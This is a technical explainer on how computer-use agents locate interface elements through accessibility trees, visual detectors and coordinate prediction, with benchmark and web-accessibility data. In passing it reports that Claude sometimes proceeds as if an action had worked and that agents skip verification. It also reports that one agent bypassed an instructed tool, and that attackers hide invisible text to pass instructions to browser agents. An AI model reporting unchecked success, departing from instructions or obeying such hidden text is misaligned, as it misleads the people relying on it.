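# How computer-use agents find what to click: accessibility data, visual detection and where each fails

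## How an agent turns an instruction into a click

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by observing a graphical interface and issuing actions such as clicks and keystrokes. Given a request in ordinary language, such as "propose some meeting dates and email them to the team", the agent operates the calendar and the mail program through the same windows and menus a person would use. Early research agents were mostly specialised neural networks that learned by trial and error. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's move since then to large language models, and increasingly to models that accept images as well as text. These models have broad knowledge of software and of what people want from it, but putting a pointer on the right button has proved to be a separate skill.

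That skill is called grounding, which means mapping an intention, such as "press Send", to the element or screen position to act on. An element is one thing on the screen that a user can read or act on, such as a button, field, menu item or icon. People do this mapping without noticing, but it is harder for a program because a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about two million places to click, and a Send button 80 pixels wide and 30 high covers 2,400 of them.

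### The loop

An agent observes the screen, decides what to do, acts, and repeats. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At step *t* the computer is in some state *s*ₜ, which includes every running program, file and hidden window. The agent receives only an observation *o*ₜ, such as a screenshot, and produces an action *a*ₜ, such as a click at the point (300, 540). The computer then moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.

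Sager and colleagues express the agent's side of this as a policy:

*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *o*ₜ, *i*, *h*ₜ )

The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the current observation, the instruction *i* and the history *h*ₜ of what it has seen and done. The history matters because a screenshot of a shopping site may not show what the agent put in the basket three steps ago. It also uses many tokens, the units of text and image that a model processes. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, puts one screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so old screenshots add up quickly in a long task.

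The model acts on the computer only through a harness, the software that supplies observations and tools and carries out the model's actions. In Anthropic's version, Claude might request a left click at (512, 742). The developer's program then performs the click on a virtual desktop and sends the result back to Claude. The loop ends when Claude stops requesting actions. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle for the company's models. In both systems, the model can also request several actions at once, such as a click on a search box, some typing and a new screenshot. This saves time, but the model receives no observations between the first action and the last, so Anthropic tells developers to abandon the rest of a batch as soon as one action fails.

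### One step, four jobs

Suppose a finished draft is open in a mail program and the instruction is "Send this email". The agent may need only one pass through its loop, in which it represents the screen, chooses the target, carries out the action and checks the result.

The harness represents the screen for the model as a screenshot, a text list of the elements, or both. If this representation omits the Send button, because the list is incomplete or the screenshot is too coarse, the model can do little more than guess.

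To choose the target, the agent decides to "press Send" and then identifies the Send button. The window may well contain a small arrow beside it for scheduled sending, a second draft with its own Send button, or a paper-plane icon with no text.

Next, the harness carries out the action, and the click can miss even if the model chose the right target. Harnesses often shrink screenshots to fit a model's image limits. On a display of 1512 by 982 pixels, the sample code in Anthropic's documentation shrinks each side by about 12%, so a button at (1200, 800) on the display appears at about (1056, 704) in the screenshot. If the harness doesn't convert the model's coordinates back, it clicks about 144 pixels too far left and 96 too high. A click can also miss if the screen changes after the screenshot, for example when a banner loads and pushes the button down. The agent is then working from a stale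 observation. OpenAI's sample code guards against this by checking, immediately before the click, that the point is still inside the intended control.

The agent then looks at the interface again to check the result. The draft may have closed and the message may be in the Sent folder, or a warning about an empty subject line may have appeared, which means the message has not been sent. Agents do not always make this check. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes continues as if an action had worked, and suggests a prompt telling it to evaluate a new screenshot after every step. OpenAI advises developers to check the saved result before reporting success.

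### Planning errors and grounding errors

If the agent decides to press Discard when it should press Send, it has made a planning error, and clicking more accurately would not have helped. If it means to press Send but hits the scheduling arrow instead, it has made a grounding error. The click alone is often not enough to tell which error occurred, since the agent might have chosen the scheduling arrow on purpose. Telling them apart requires some record of what the model was trying to do.

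Xie and colleagues had such a record because their agents wrote comments alongside each command. In a sample of 550 failed runs, more than 75% contained inaccurate mouse clicks, even though the agents had planned detailed and accurate steps. After a miss, agents tended to adjust and miss again until they ran out of steps, or to open an unrelated window and fail to find their way back. Perfect aim would not necessarily have rescued all of these runs, because some may have had other faults as well. Some failures in the study had little to do with aim. For example, one agent told to reduce the brightness of an image in the editor GIMP did not know which menu held the control and tried menus at random.

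The balance has shifted since those 2024 models. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and collaborators tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on much longer tasks. They report that the agents handled individual actions well and failed mainly by losing track of constraints, missing information that arrived midway and skipping verification. Most of these are planning failures in a broad sense. Grounding is still a problem, however. The paper lists visual-spatial precision among the difficulties its tasks test, and Anthropic still publishes a troubleshooting table for stray clicks. The table attributes near misses to very small targets, distorted proportions or detail lost in shrinking the screenshot. It attributes clicks on the wrong element to ambiguous instructions or similar-looking elements nearby.

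### Three routes to the target

An agent can find the Send button through the accessibility tree, the structured list of elements that an application or browser publishes for screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind users. Each entry gives an element's role and name, and often its state, position and supported actions. Software testers also use this data, because a script that looks for "the button named Submit" keeps working after a designer moves the button. Playwright, a browser-automation tool with roots in testing, gives an agent a text snapshot in which the Submit button might have the reference e12. The agent asks for a click on e12, so the model doesn't have to handle coordinates. Some accessibility interfaces also let the harness perform a semantic action, such as "press", directly on the element without moving the mouse. All of this depends on the application providing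 proper accessibility data. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse* page recommends references for ordinary buttons, links and forms, but vision and the mouse for drawing programs, maps and custom controls without accessibility data.

Another method uses computer vision to detect elements on the screen, then has a language model choose one. A detector is a vision model that takes a screenshot and returns bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark where elements are. The harness adds any text it can recognise and gives the language model a list of candidates. Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *WINDOWS AGENTARENA*, built an agent named Navi that could use several such tools, including the text recogniser Tesseract, the general object detector Grounding DINO, and OmniParser, a model that finds text, icons and images on screens and captions the icons. Navi's language model received the candidates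 as a set-of-marks, a screenshot with numbered labels drawn on its elements, so that it could answer with a number instead of a position. A set-of-marks can also be built from the accessibility tree, as Xie and colleagues did. Detection requires no work from the application's developer, but any element the detector misses will be absent from the candidate list.

Direct coordinate prediction needs no list: a multimodal language model, one trained on images as well as text, takes the screenshot and outputs the click position, typically by writing the two coordinates as text. General-purpose models were poor at this in 2024. Xie and colleagues reported their lowest results for agents that saw only screenshots, but argued that this approach would be best in the long run because it needs only the picture. Sager and colleagues similarly described set-of-marks as a possible stopgap for models that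 had not yet been trained enough in pointing. Anthropic's desktop tool now uses direct prediction and gives every click in screenshot pixels. Agents also still use the older method, which relies on structured data. For work inside web pages, Anthropic points developers to a separate tool that reads the page, and OpenAI has one whose sample code lists each control by reference, role and label.

### The benchmarks

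Four collections of test tasks recur in the evidence on these routes.

OSWorld consists of 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, in real programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. A script checks the final state of the machine, not the steps the agent took. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script checks the browser's cookie data. Thirty of the tasks are impossible by design, and an agent passes those by recognising that they can't be done. Xie and colleagues report that computer science students who had not seen the tasks before completed about 72% of them. Some results cover only 361 tasks, because XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* project page lets evaluators leave out eight that depend on Google Drive.

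OSWorld-Verified is a repaired version of the OSWorld benchmark. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, worked through about 300 reported problems (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). Websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors, some scripts rejected correct work, and some instructions were ambiguous. For example, one task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs without making clear whether the blank line between them counted. The team mostly rewrote the scoring scripts and left the tasks alone, but scores from before and after the repair are still not strictly comparable.

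OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is a new set of 108 long workflows across desktop programs and simulated web services. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original OSWorld. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints. On its *OSWorld 2.0* page, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, distinguishes binary accuracy, which requires completing the entire workflow, from a partial score for the share of checkpoints met. Claude Opus 4.8 earned more than half of the partial credit but completed about a fifth of the tasks.

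Windows Agent Arena contains 154 tasks on Windows and also scores the final state. Bonatti and colleagues adapted about two thirds of them from OSWorld and wrote the rest for Windows programs and settings. Because so many tasks come from OSWorld, agreement between the two benchmarks is weaker evidence than agreement between two built independently.

### One click or a whole task

All four benchmarks measure a task success rate, the share of whole tasks that an agent finishes. Work on grounding often reports a much narrower measure, the grounding score. An evaluator shows a model one image and one short instruction, such as "click Send", and typically marks the answer correct if the point falls inside the button's bounding box. The screen doesn't change after the click, so the model has no chance to notice a mistake.

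A good grounding score therefore does not guarantee finished tasks. An OSWorld task takes an agent about 30 steps on average, so even a low rate of misses can make it fail, and the agent still has to know which button it wants. An agent with mediocre aim can still finish a task by using keyboard shortcuts, noticing a miss and trying again, or avoiding the interface altogether. Xie and colleagues watched one agent trim a video with a typed command although the instruction had told it to use GIMP. A fixed set of recorded screens cannot account for such alternatives, an objection that Bonatti and colleagues raise against static benchmarks in general. Sager and colleagues want task success, measured in a standard way, to become the norm for comparing agents.

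A success rate is a poor measure for comparing ways of finding a target, because a run scores zero whether the agent misunderstood the request, missed the button or was marked wrong by a faulty scoring script. Agents that find targets differently often use different language models too. The more informative experiments hold the model fixed and change only its input. Xie and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, running each with the accessibility tree alone, the screenshot alone, both together, and set-of-marks input.

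## Reading accessibility data, and where it is missing or wrong

Accessibility data comes from the application itself. The first graphical programs drew their buttons directly on the screen and kept their own record of each one's position, so that a click there would run the right code. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) describes the shift to user-interface toolkits, which are libraries of ready-made buttons, text boxes and menus. A toolkit button has a role, a state such as "pressed" or "disabled", and sometimes a value, and the platform makes this information available to other software.

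Standard controls provide much of this information automatically. A button with the caption "Send" normally takes its accessible name from the caption. If the button shows only a paper plane icon, the developer has to add a name that most users will never see. A developer who draws a control from scratch also has to supply its role, state, position and supported actions.

### From the application to the model

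Windows publishes accessibility data through UI Automation. *LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) describes it as a tree with the desktop at the root, application windows beneath, and menus, buttons and text fields inside the windows. Each element has the usual name, role and position, plus "control patterns" that state which operations it supports. The macOS equivalent is the Accessibility API, with attributes such as AXRole, AXTitle and AXPosition. Linux desktops use AT-SPI, the Assistive Technology Service Provider Interface. On Android, a harness can obtain a hierarchy that gives each element's class, text, description, corner coordinates and flags such as "clickable".

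A browser builds an accessibility tree for each page. It starts from the HTML, where a button tag implies the role of button, and adds any ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications) attributes, which developers use to declare roles, names and states that the HTML doesn't convey. It leaves out wrappers that exist only for layout. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)", whose HTML runs to more than 100 lines. In the tree, the field takes two entries, a heading and a text box marked as required. Vardanyan founded FillApp, which has a commercial browser agent, and draws mostly on experience of running it.

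The harness then has to walk the tree and decide what to keep. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this for *ScaleCUA* on Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, Android and the web to collect training data for agents. Their Windows program starts at the foreground window and works down the tree branch by branch. It discards controls that have an implausible size or lie off the screen, then any that something else covers. For each remaining control, it records the type, name, bounding box and whether the control is enabled. On macOS, the program stops at a fixed depth and multiplies every position by the display's scale factor, because the accessibility interface gives positions in logical units and the screenshot is in physical pixels. They could not get a tree from iPhones and iPads, where Apple restricts access to layout information, so they ran a detector on the screenshots instead.

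Finally, the harness turns the records into text. Xie and colleagues used a table with one row per element, giving its tag, name, text, position and size. Browser tools tend to use indented lines with a short reference for each element the agent can operate. An invented tree for an email window might look like this:

```
window "New message"
  button "Send" [ref=e1] at (96,118) size 80x30, actions: press
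  button "Send options" [ref=e2] at (176,118) size 24x30, collapsed, actions: press, expand
  textbox "To" [ref=e3] at (96,160) size 600x28, value "team@example.org"
  textbox "Subject" [ref=e4] at (96,196) size 600x28, value ""
  textbox "Message" [ref=e5] at (96,232) size 600x300, value "Could everyone manage Tuesday?"
  text "This message has no subject."
```

The model can now answer "press e1", or fill in e4 first if it has read the last line. That line has no reference because a user can't operate it. agent-desktop, a tool that controls macOS applications, follows the same convention. It gives references to buttons, links, text fields and other interactive elements, and normally includes labels and groups only for context. It renumbers the elements in each snapshot, so e1 may be a different button in the next one. The user must grant it accessibility permission in the system settings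 before it can read anything.

### Pressing the button without the mouse

Given "press e1", the harness can perform a semantic action by looking up the element and calling its press operation (Invoke in UI Automation, AXPress on macOS). The application then runs the button's code, wherever the button is on the screen. The harness could instead calculate the centre of the bounding box, here (136, 133), and simulate a mouse click there. The operating system would deliver the click to whatever was on top at that point, which might be Send or a notification that had just slid over it.

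A semantic action avoids aiming errors, but not every control supports one. Some custom web controls respond to the pointer going down, an event that a scripted click doesn't produce. Vardanyan reports drop-down menus that don't respond to the browser tool's standard "select option" command, so the agent has to click to open the menu and then click the option. A semantic press can also activate a button behind a web page's pop-up that no user could have reached with a mouse. agent-desktop tries the accessibility operations first and falls back on mouse events when they fail.

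An agent that reads an accessibility tree doesn't necessarily use semantic actions. For example, Xie and colleagues' agents received each element's top-left corner and size, worked out a point to click and wrote a mouse command in Python instead. Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026) point out in *A11y-Compressor* that a model may copy the corner it was given, and a click on the very corner of a rounded button can miss. They replaced the corner and size with the centre point.

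Even a click on the centre of an element's bounding box can do the wrong thing or nothing. Liu and colleagues found Android elements whose single bounding box covered a play button, the author's name and a menu button, so taps in different parts of it did different things. They also found that tapping either the text or the switch works for the Wi-Fi setting in Android's own settings, but only the switch responds on iOS, so a click on the centre of the row does nothing.

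A harness can also apply rules to element names. Vardanyan suggests blocking any click on an element whose label contains "refund" or "delete" unless the user has confirmed it. A click specified only by coordinates comes with no label to check, but on Windows the harness can use UI Automation to look up the element at that point, as Thota's prototype does. In both cases, the rule works only if the label exists and is correct.

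### Making the tree short enough to read

A raw accessibility tree can be very long. Xie and colleagues say the unfiltered XML in OSWorld runs to millions of tokens because it has so many elements, redundant attributes and markup. They kept only elements that passed tests of role, visibility, availability and content, and only a few attributes of each. They still warn that the tree's leaves, which contain no other elements, can take up tens of thousands of tokens.

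Takeshita and colleagues measured how much further this can go. They started from the filtered list that OSWorld agents commonly use and applied hand-written rules. The rules merge duplicates, drop irrelevant elements, shorten long paragraphs, put any open dialog under its own heading and group the rest by screen region. They compared the result with LineRetriever, which uses a small language model to pick out lines that look relevant to the task. The agent in every case was Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model small enough to run locally, and it attempted 358 OSWorld tasks.

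| Average input tokens | Filtered list | LineRetriever | A11y-Compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc | 30,181 | 9,115 | 3,438 |
| VS Code | 7,228 | 2,790 | 2,767 |
| Chrome | 5,538 | 2,060 | 1,741 |
| Thunderbird | 3,040 | 1,709 | 2,045 |
| Operating-system tasks | 820 | 381 | 536 |
| All tasks | 8,758 | 3,096 | 1,910 |
| Task success rate, all tasks | 15.6% | 15.1% | 20.7% |

The rules cut the input to 22% of its former length, with the largest reduction in the spreadsheet, where every cell is an element. Success rose by 5.1 percentage points, or about 18 tasks, which is a modest gain, especially as a task counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. Shortening alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. No set of rules raised success when Takeshita and colleagues applied it by itself. Success stayed at 15.6% with only the rules for removing redundancy, and fell to 13.4%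 with only the dialog rules or only the grouping rules.

The Thunderbird results illustrate how careless pruning can hurt an agent's performance. LineRetriever gave the model the shortest input for the mail program, but the agent solved two of the 15 tasks, compared with four using the full list and seven using the rules. Fifteen tasks are too few to measure the effect reliably, but Takeshita and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. At the start of a task the agent is still exploring, and neither a person nor the small model can yet tell which lines will matter. If the task is to change the signature on outgoing mail, for example, lines containing "signature" look relevant, but the agent may first need a menu button named "Account Settings".

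Vardanyan also uses a small model to trim the tree, but lets the main model retrieve what was removed. The small model receives the full tree and the recent history, and returns the ranges of references worth keeping. Its instructions are to keep every interactive element but cut repetitive lists, so a page of 50 products might shrink to the first five. A marker shows which references are gone. On pages of 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, this reduced the main model's input to 500 to 1,000 tokens per step. The agent made 34% more tool calls, partly to retrieve removed content, but the total cost fell by about 57%. These figures come from one long task with one pair of models, and the saving would be smaller on simpler pages.

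Keeping old accessibility trees also lengthens the model's input. A harness that keeps a 10,000-token tree after every action has accumulated 200,000 tokens after 20 actions. Vardanyan's harness keeps only the latest tree, along with short notes the model writes about what it has done. After 15 actions, its input was around 12,600 tokens, compared with more than 43,000 for a version that kept everything. The notes must include any details the agent will need later, such as an order number, because those details are no longer in its input once it switches to another tab.

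Simple filters also remove useful information. The *Snapshots* documentation for agent-browser recommends an option that returns only interactive elements. In the email window above, this would remove "This message has no subject", the one line that should have stopped the agent from pressing Send. Another option limits depth, which removes anything deep in the page, even if it is useful.

What counts as noise also depends on the purpose. On Windows, Liu and colleagues removed controls with words such as "close" and "save" in their names, because pressing one might have interrupted their automatic exploration. On Ubuntu, they excluded cells, text and icons from the elements their program could act on. For web pages, they argue for aggressive filtering and accept the loss of some valid elements. This is reasonable when collecting training examples, because more can always be collected, but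 an agent that has to edit and save a spreadsheet needs its cells and the save button.

### What goes wrong in the tree

Playwright's documentation calls the precision of tree snapshots "exact" and that of screenshots "approximate". Snapshots are exact in that a reference such as e17 identifies only one element. But that element may be covered, misnamed or in the wrong place, and the one the agent needs may be missing from the tree.

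Accessibility data is most incomplete where an application draws its own content. A web page can include a canvas, a rectangle that the page's code paints pixel by pixel. The browser has a record of the canvas but not of what the code has painted on it. Vardanyan names Google Sheets, Figma and Canva as products that work mainly on canvases. An agent that relies only on the accessibility tree could find an ordinary HTML toolbar around a drawing but not the shapes in it.

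Desktop programs have similar gaps. Liu and colleagues found that the accessibility tree for macOS's System Settings omitted the controls in the right-hand pane, where most of the settings are. They recovered the missing controls by running the detector OmniParser on the screenshot. In PyCharm and Android Studio, which are Java programs, the ordinary Windows accessibility interface returned an incomplete tree. The complete tree appeared when the harness requested it through a separate interface, the Java Access Bridge, so missing data may mean that the harness used the wrong interface.

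Many controls appear in the tree without a name. An entry that reads only "button" shows that something can be pressed but not what pressing it does. Vardanyan finds such buttons even in well-known form builders, where they open date pickers and drop-down menus. Some sites also put a field's help text at the end of the page's code, with nothing to connect it to the field, so that it is easier to display on top of other content. A sighted user sees the help text beside the field, but in the tree it may be hundreds of lines away.

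A harness can sometimes guess a missing name. On macOS, Liu and colleagues inferred labels for buttons and text fields from nearby text, and on web pages they combined more than 12 attributes that might contain a description. Wrong information is harder to correct. Some web developers give ordinary images the role of button, so an agent may try to click something that does nothing. In commercial Android apps, Liu and colleagues often found a container marked "clickable" with every element inside it marked as not clickable, so a filter for clickable elements would discard the parts a user taps. They marked the elements inside such containers as clickable too, unless one of them already was.

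The tree may contain only part of a long list. To save memory, many applications use virtualised lists, which create elements only for the rows on the screen and perhaps a few on either side, and reuse them as the user scrolls. An inbox of 10,000 messages might contribute 30 rows to the tree. An agent that searches the tree for an off-screen message finds nothing, and may report that the message doesn't exist. It has to scroll or use the program's search box, then read the tree again. The tree includes only the parts of a page that have already been built, which limits an advantage Vardanyan sees in trees, that the agent can see the whole page without scrolling.

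The tree can also contain elements that the agent can't reach. When a dialog opens, the controls behind it usually stay in the list, and a flattened list doesn't show which controls are in front. Takeshita and colleagues followed an agent on an airline's website, where a privacy dialog covered the booking form. With the ordinary list, the agent tried to change the departure airport behind the dialog and made no progress. When the list put the dialog under its own heading, the agent turned on the two settings the dialog required, confirmed, and went on to the form.

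Liu and colleagues found elements hidden behind others on every kind of system. On Android, side drawers and floating menus left "ghost" targets underneath them. The Windows tree contained no information about layers, so they looked for boxes that contained only solid colour, a sign that something else was on top. Web pages allow a better test, because a script can query the browser for the topmost element at a given point. They ran this check at the centre of each candidate and dropped those that something else covered, though some hidden elements remained.

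An accessibility tree can contain redundant elements. Takeshita and colleagues show a "Read more" link that appears once as a link and again as plain text at almost the same position. On Ubuntu, Liu and colleagues had to remove large containers that only surrounded the real controls. A tree can also contain text the user cannot see, such as white writing on a white background, and attackers have used such text to pass instructions to browser agents.

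Positions can be wrong across an entire window. On Ubuntu, Liu and colleagues noticed that certain applications reported incorrect coordinates for every element just after launch, as if the whole tree had been shifted to one side. An error of 40 pixels would be enough to miss the Send button. They found that a few random interactions with the window corrected the coordinates, but they don't explain why. This remedy is tolerable in a virtual machine set up for collecting data, but risky in somebody's mail program. Where the control supports a semantic action, using it would avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on coordinates.

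A large tree uses many tokens and also takes time to read, because the harness usually has to request elements and their properties from another program. The screen can change in the meantime. Liu and colleagues describe video players whose controls fade out after a moment, so the harness records a pause button that is gone by the time it takes the screenshot. They waited for pages to settle and kept the pointer over the video so that the controls stayed visible. On Android, the standard command for exporting the hierarchy failed on some pages, and they had to replace it with another tool.

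### How often the data is faulty

The best figures are for the web. Every year WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, runs an automatic checker on the home pages of the million most popular sites. In 2025 it found detectable failures to meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, on 94.8% of them, with an average of 51 errors per page (WebAIM, 2025). In 2026 the average rose to 56.1 errors (WebAIM, 2026), and the share of failing pages rose to 95.9%, according to Ott's table of the yearly results.

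These totals overstate the problem for an agent that reads the tree. The most common error by far is text with too little contrast against its background, which accounted for 29.6 of the 51 errors on the average page in 2025. Faint text is a real obstacle for people with poor sight, but its wording reaches the tree intact. The errors that matter more to an agent are missing names, and WebAIM counted these separately in 2025:

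| Fault | How common in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Form inputs without a proper label | 34.2% of inputs, on 48.2% of pages |
| Links with no text | on 45.4% of pages |
| Buttons with no text | on 29.6% of pages |
| Images without alternative text | 18.5% of images, on 55.5% of pages |

More than four in ten of the images without alternative text were links, so the agent would find a link with no description of where it leads.

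About a third of form inputs lacked labels, which is a high rate for something agents so often have to fill in. Roughly half of the pages had no unlabelled inputs, so how often an agent meets one depends heavily on the site. Shopping pages, where people are likely to send agents, averaged 71 errors of all kinds, the most of any category, while government pages averaged 37. The scan covered only home pages, so it left out most of the checkout forms, account settings and booking calendars where agents do their work. Checkers also find missing names more easily than misleading ones.

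Part of the rise in errors in 2026 reflects bigger pages. Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* (2026) gives an average of 1,437 elements per home page, up from WebAIM's figure of 1,257 the year before. There was about one error for every 26 elements, compared with one for every 25 in 2025. By this crude measure, each element was no more likely to have an error, but an agent had more elements to read and more errors to run into.

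For mobile apps, Bigham cites earlier studies that found at least one metadata error on more than 90% of screens on both iOS and Android. Many screens had tens or hundreds. The chance that the particular button an agent needs will be unusable must be a good deal lower, but these figures don't measure it. There is even less evidence on desktop programs. Liu and colleagues say that desktop accessibility trees "often contain missing attributes" and give examples of the faults, but don't count them.

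Scans of this kind also miss faults that appear only in use. *A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that presses keys at random and monitors how the page responds. One of its rules is that when a dialog opens, the keyboard focus should move into it. A dialog can have the correct role and name and still break this rule, and an agent that then presses Tab and Enter will operate the page behind it. On 31 test websites the checker reported 309 failures, of which the researchers confirmed 274. They generated the sites for the study and modeled them on real ones, so the count is weak evidence of how common such failures are on the live web.

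### Why developers leave it incomplete

Vardanyan thinks developers omit accessibility data because they haven't put in the extra work, not because they mean to. Little in their daily routine reminds them to add it, since an unnamed button looks and behaves like a named one to anyone using a mouse. Developers, managers and customers won't notice the missing name unless they turn on a screen reader.

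A plain HTML drop-down menu comes with its role, state and keyboard behaviour, but many companies build their own from generic boxes to match their brand. They then have to restore those features through ARIA. WebAIM found in 2025 that 35% of menus built with ARIA created accessibility barriers because they lacked some of the necessary markup or behaviour. Pages that used ARIA averaged 57 errors, against 27 for pages without it, though WebAIM cautions that ARIA isn't necessarily the cause, since the pages that use it are also more complex. Much of a page's code also comes from elsewhere. Pages with almost any of the popular advertising systems had more errors than those without, and a site's developers may have little power to correct an advertiser's markup.

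Accessibility errors persist only partly because people don't know how to fix them. Six types of error accounted for 96% of the errors WebAIM detected in 2025, and the same six had been the most common for five years. All have well-known fixes, and adding a label to a field can take a minute. In its comment on the 2026 results, WebAIM argues that the barriers persist because organisations easily overlook their effect on disabled people and rank accessibility below other priorities.

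Legal pressure has not yet fixed this. The European Accessibility Act took effect across the EU on 28 June 2025, with penalties for companies that don't comply. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) describes the results of WebAIM's next scan, in February 2026, as the first clear reversal in the survey's history. The scan covers a million sites worldwide, many of them outside the Act's reach, so it is not a fair test of the law. But agents that depend on accessibility data will be working with incomplete trees for some time.

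## Detecting elements in the pixels

A detector works from an image of the screen, so it can find visible elements that the accessibility tree may omit or describe too poorly to be useful, such as an unnamed button or a shape drawn on a canvas. Its bounding boxes don't include the names, states and actions that a good tree provides, so other software has to reconstruct what it can of these from the image.

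Screen readers used pixels long before agents did. OutSpoken, a screen reader for Windows 3.1, let users label an icon and then recognised that icon by its appearance. Zhang, de Greef and colleagues cite it in *Screen Recognition* (2021) as a forerunner of their own system, which Apple built to supply missing accessibility data to VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader. They trained a detector on 77,637 screens from 4,068 iPhone apps, on which forty workers had marked the visible elements. On 59% of the screens, at least one marked element had no match in the app's accessibility data, and 4% of screens exposed no accessible elements. The detector took about 10 milliseconds per screen on an iPhone 11. Zhang and colleagues added text recognition, a classifier for 38 common kinds of icon and rules for grouping related elements. Nine screen-reader users tried the system and were able to use some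 apps that had been inaccessible before.

Early agents often borrowed general-purpose detectors. Navi, Bonatti and colleagues' Windows agent, could use Grounding DINO, which looks for whatever objects a text prompt describes. In *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared Grounding DINO with a detector they had trained on interfaces, keeping the rest of their system the same. On ScreenSpot, a benchmark of more than 600 screenshots with instructions that each refer to one element, the system found the right desktop icon 44.9% of the time with Grounding DINO and 63.6% with their own detector. Across all platforms and kinds of element, the gain was smaller, from 68.7% to 73.0%.

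### From a screenshot to a numbered list

OmniParser, a system by Lu and colleagues, has become a common choice for agents that work from screenshots. It first runs a YOLO detector on the image to find regions a user could click. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a family of detectors that dates from 2016. *YOLO26* (2025) contrasts it with older two-stage detectors, which first propose regions that might contain something and then classify each one. A YOLO model predicts the boxes and their classes together, which makes it fast. Each box has a confidence score between 0 and 1.

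OmniParser also runs optical character recognition (OCR), which finds text in an image and converts it into characters. The two sets of boxes overlap. For example, a Send button can produce one box for the button and another for the word on it. OmniParser removes boxes that overlap by more than 90%.

Many of the remaining boxes contain an icon and no text. OmniParser crops each icon from the screenshot and passes it to a captioning model, which writes a short description. The first version used BLIP-2, which, without further training, described one icon as "a grey and white image of a gear wheel". After Lu and colleagues trained it on 7,185 icons with descriptions written by GPT-4o, it described the same icon as "Settings". These descriptions greatly help the language model choose a box. On 112 handmade tasks, GPT-4V chose the right number 70.5% of the time from the labelled screenshot alone,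 and 93.8% when it also had the text and icon descriptions.

Finally, OmniParser numbers the boxes, draws the numbers on the screenshot as a set-of-marks and returns the descriptions as a list. An invented list for the email window in the previous section might look like this:

```
1  control "Send" at (95,117) size 82x32
2  control "a downward-pointing arrow" at (177,119) size 22x28
3  control "To team@example.org" at (96,160) size 600x28
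4  text "Subject" at (104,202) size 58x16
5  text "Could everyone manage Tuesday?" at (104,240) size 236x18
6  text "This message has no subject." at (96,540) size 210x18
```

The accessibility tree for this window labeled the second element "Send options" and showed that it was a closed menu. In this list, it is only an arrow. The list includes the word printed in the empty Subject field but doesn't show that there is a field to fill in. Clicking that word would probably still put the cursor in the field.

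Microsoft released a second version in February 2025. Lu, Dhome-Casanova and colleagues report in *OmniParser V2* that they trained both models on more data and improved the detection of small elements. They also gave the captioning model smaller images, which cut the delay by 60%. Microsoft's model card lists a YOLOv8 detector and a new captioning model, Florence-2.

### Labels taken from web pages

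Training a detector requires screenshots with the correct boxes marked. Apple had people mark them. Lu and colleagues instead started from a sample of 100,000 popular web addresses and collected the positions of interactive elements from the DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's internal tree of everything on a page. This gave them about 67,000 labelled screenshots.

Labels taken from a page's code repeat the mistakes in that code, and a detector trained on them can reproduce those mistakes even though it never reads the code of the page it is analyzing. If a site gives a decorative image the role of button, the image is labeled as something to click. If a developer builds a menu from generic boxes and never declares it interactive, it is labeled as background, and the detector learns to ignore menus that look like it. Mistakes that vary from site to site may partly cancel out over thousands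 of pages, but mistakes that many developers share will not.

Such labels need a lot of cleaning. In *Moving Beyond Sparse Grounding with Complete Screen Parsing Supervision*, Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues (2026) built ScreenParse, a training set with 21 million labelled elements on 771,000 web screenshots. Their raw labels included invisible items, layout wrappers and several near-identical boxes around the same control. They removed most boxes smaller than four square pixels or larger than half the window, along with near duplicates. A vision-language model then corrected the element types and scored the boxes on each page, and the team dropped pages that scored below 0.70. Some errors from advertisements and overlays remained.

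### Scoring a detector

An evaluator compares the detector's boxes with a set of correct ones. The two rarely coincide exactly, so the evaluator measures their overlap with intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

Identical boxes have an intersection over union (IoU) of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Suppose a Send button is 80 pixels wide and 30 high, and the detector draws a box of the right size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 60 × 30 = 1,800 square pixels. Together they cover 2,400 + 2,400 − 1,800 = 3,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 1,800 / 3,000 = 0.6.

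Evaluators usually count a detected box as correct if its IoU with the element's true box is at least 0.5. Above that value, a click on the centre of the detected box always lands inside the true one, because the overlap takes up more than half the detected box's width and more than half its height. But this test is stricter than clicking requires, especially for small elements. If the detected box for a 12 by 12 pixel icon is the right size but 4 pixels off both horizontally and vertically, its IoU is 64 ÷ 224, or about 0.29, yet its centre is still on the icon.

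Two further measures describe the whole set of boxes:

precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes returned

recall = elements found ÷ all elements that are really there

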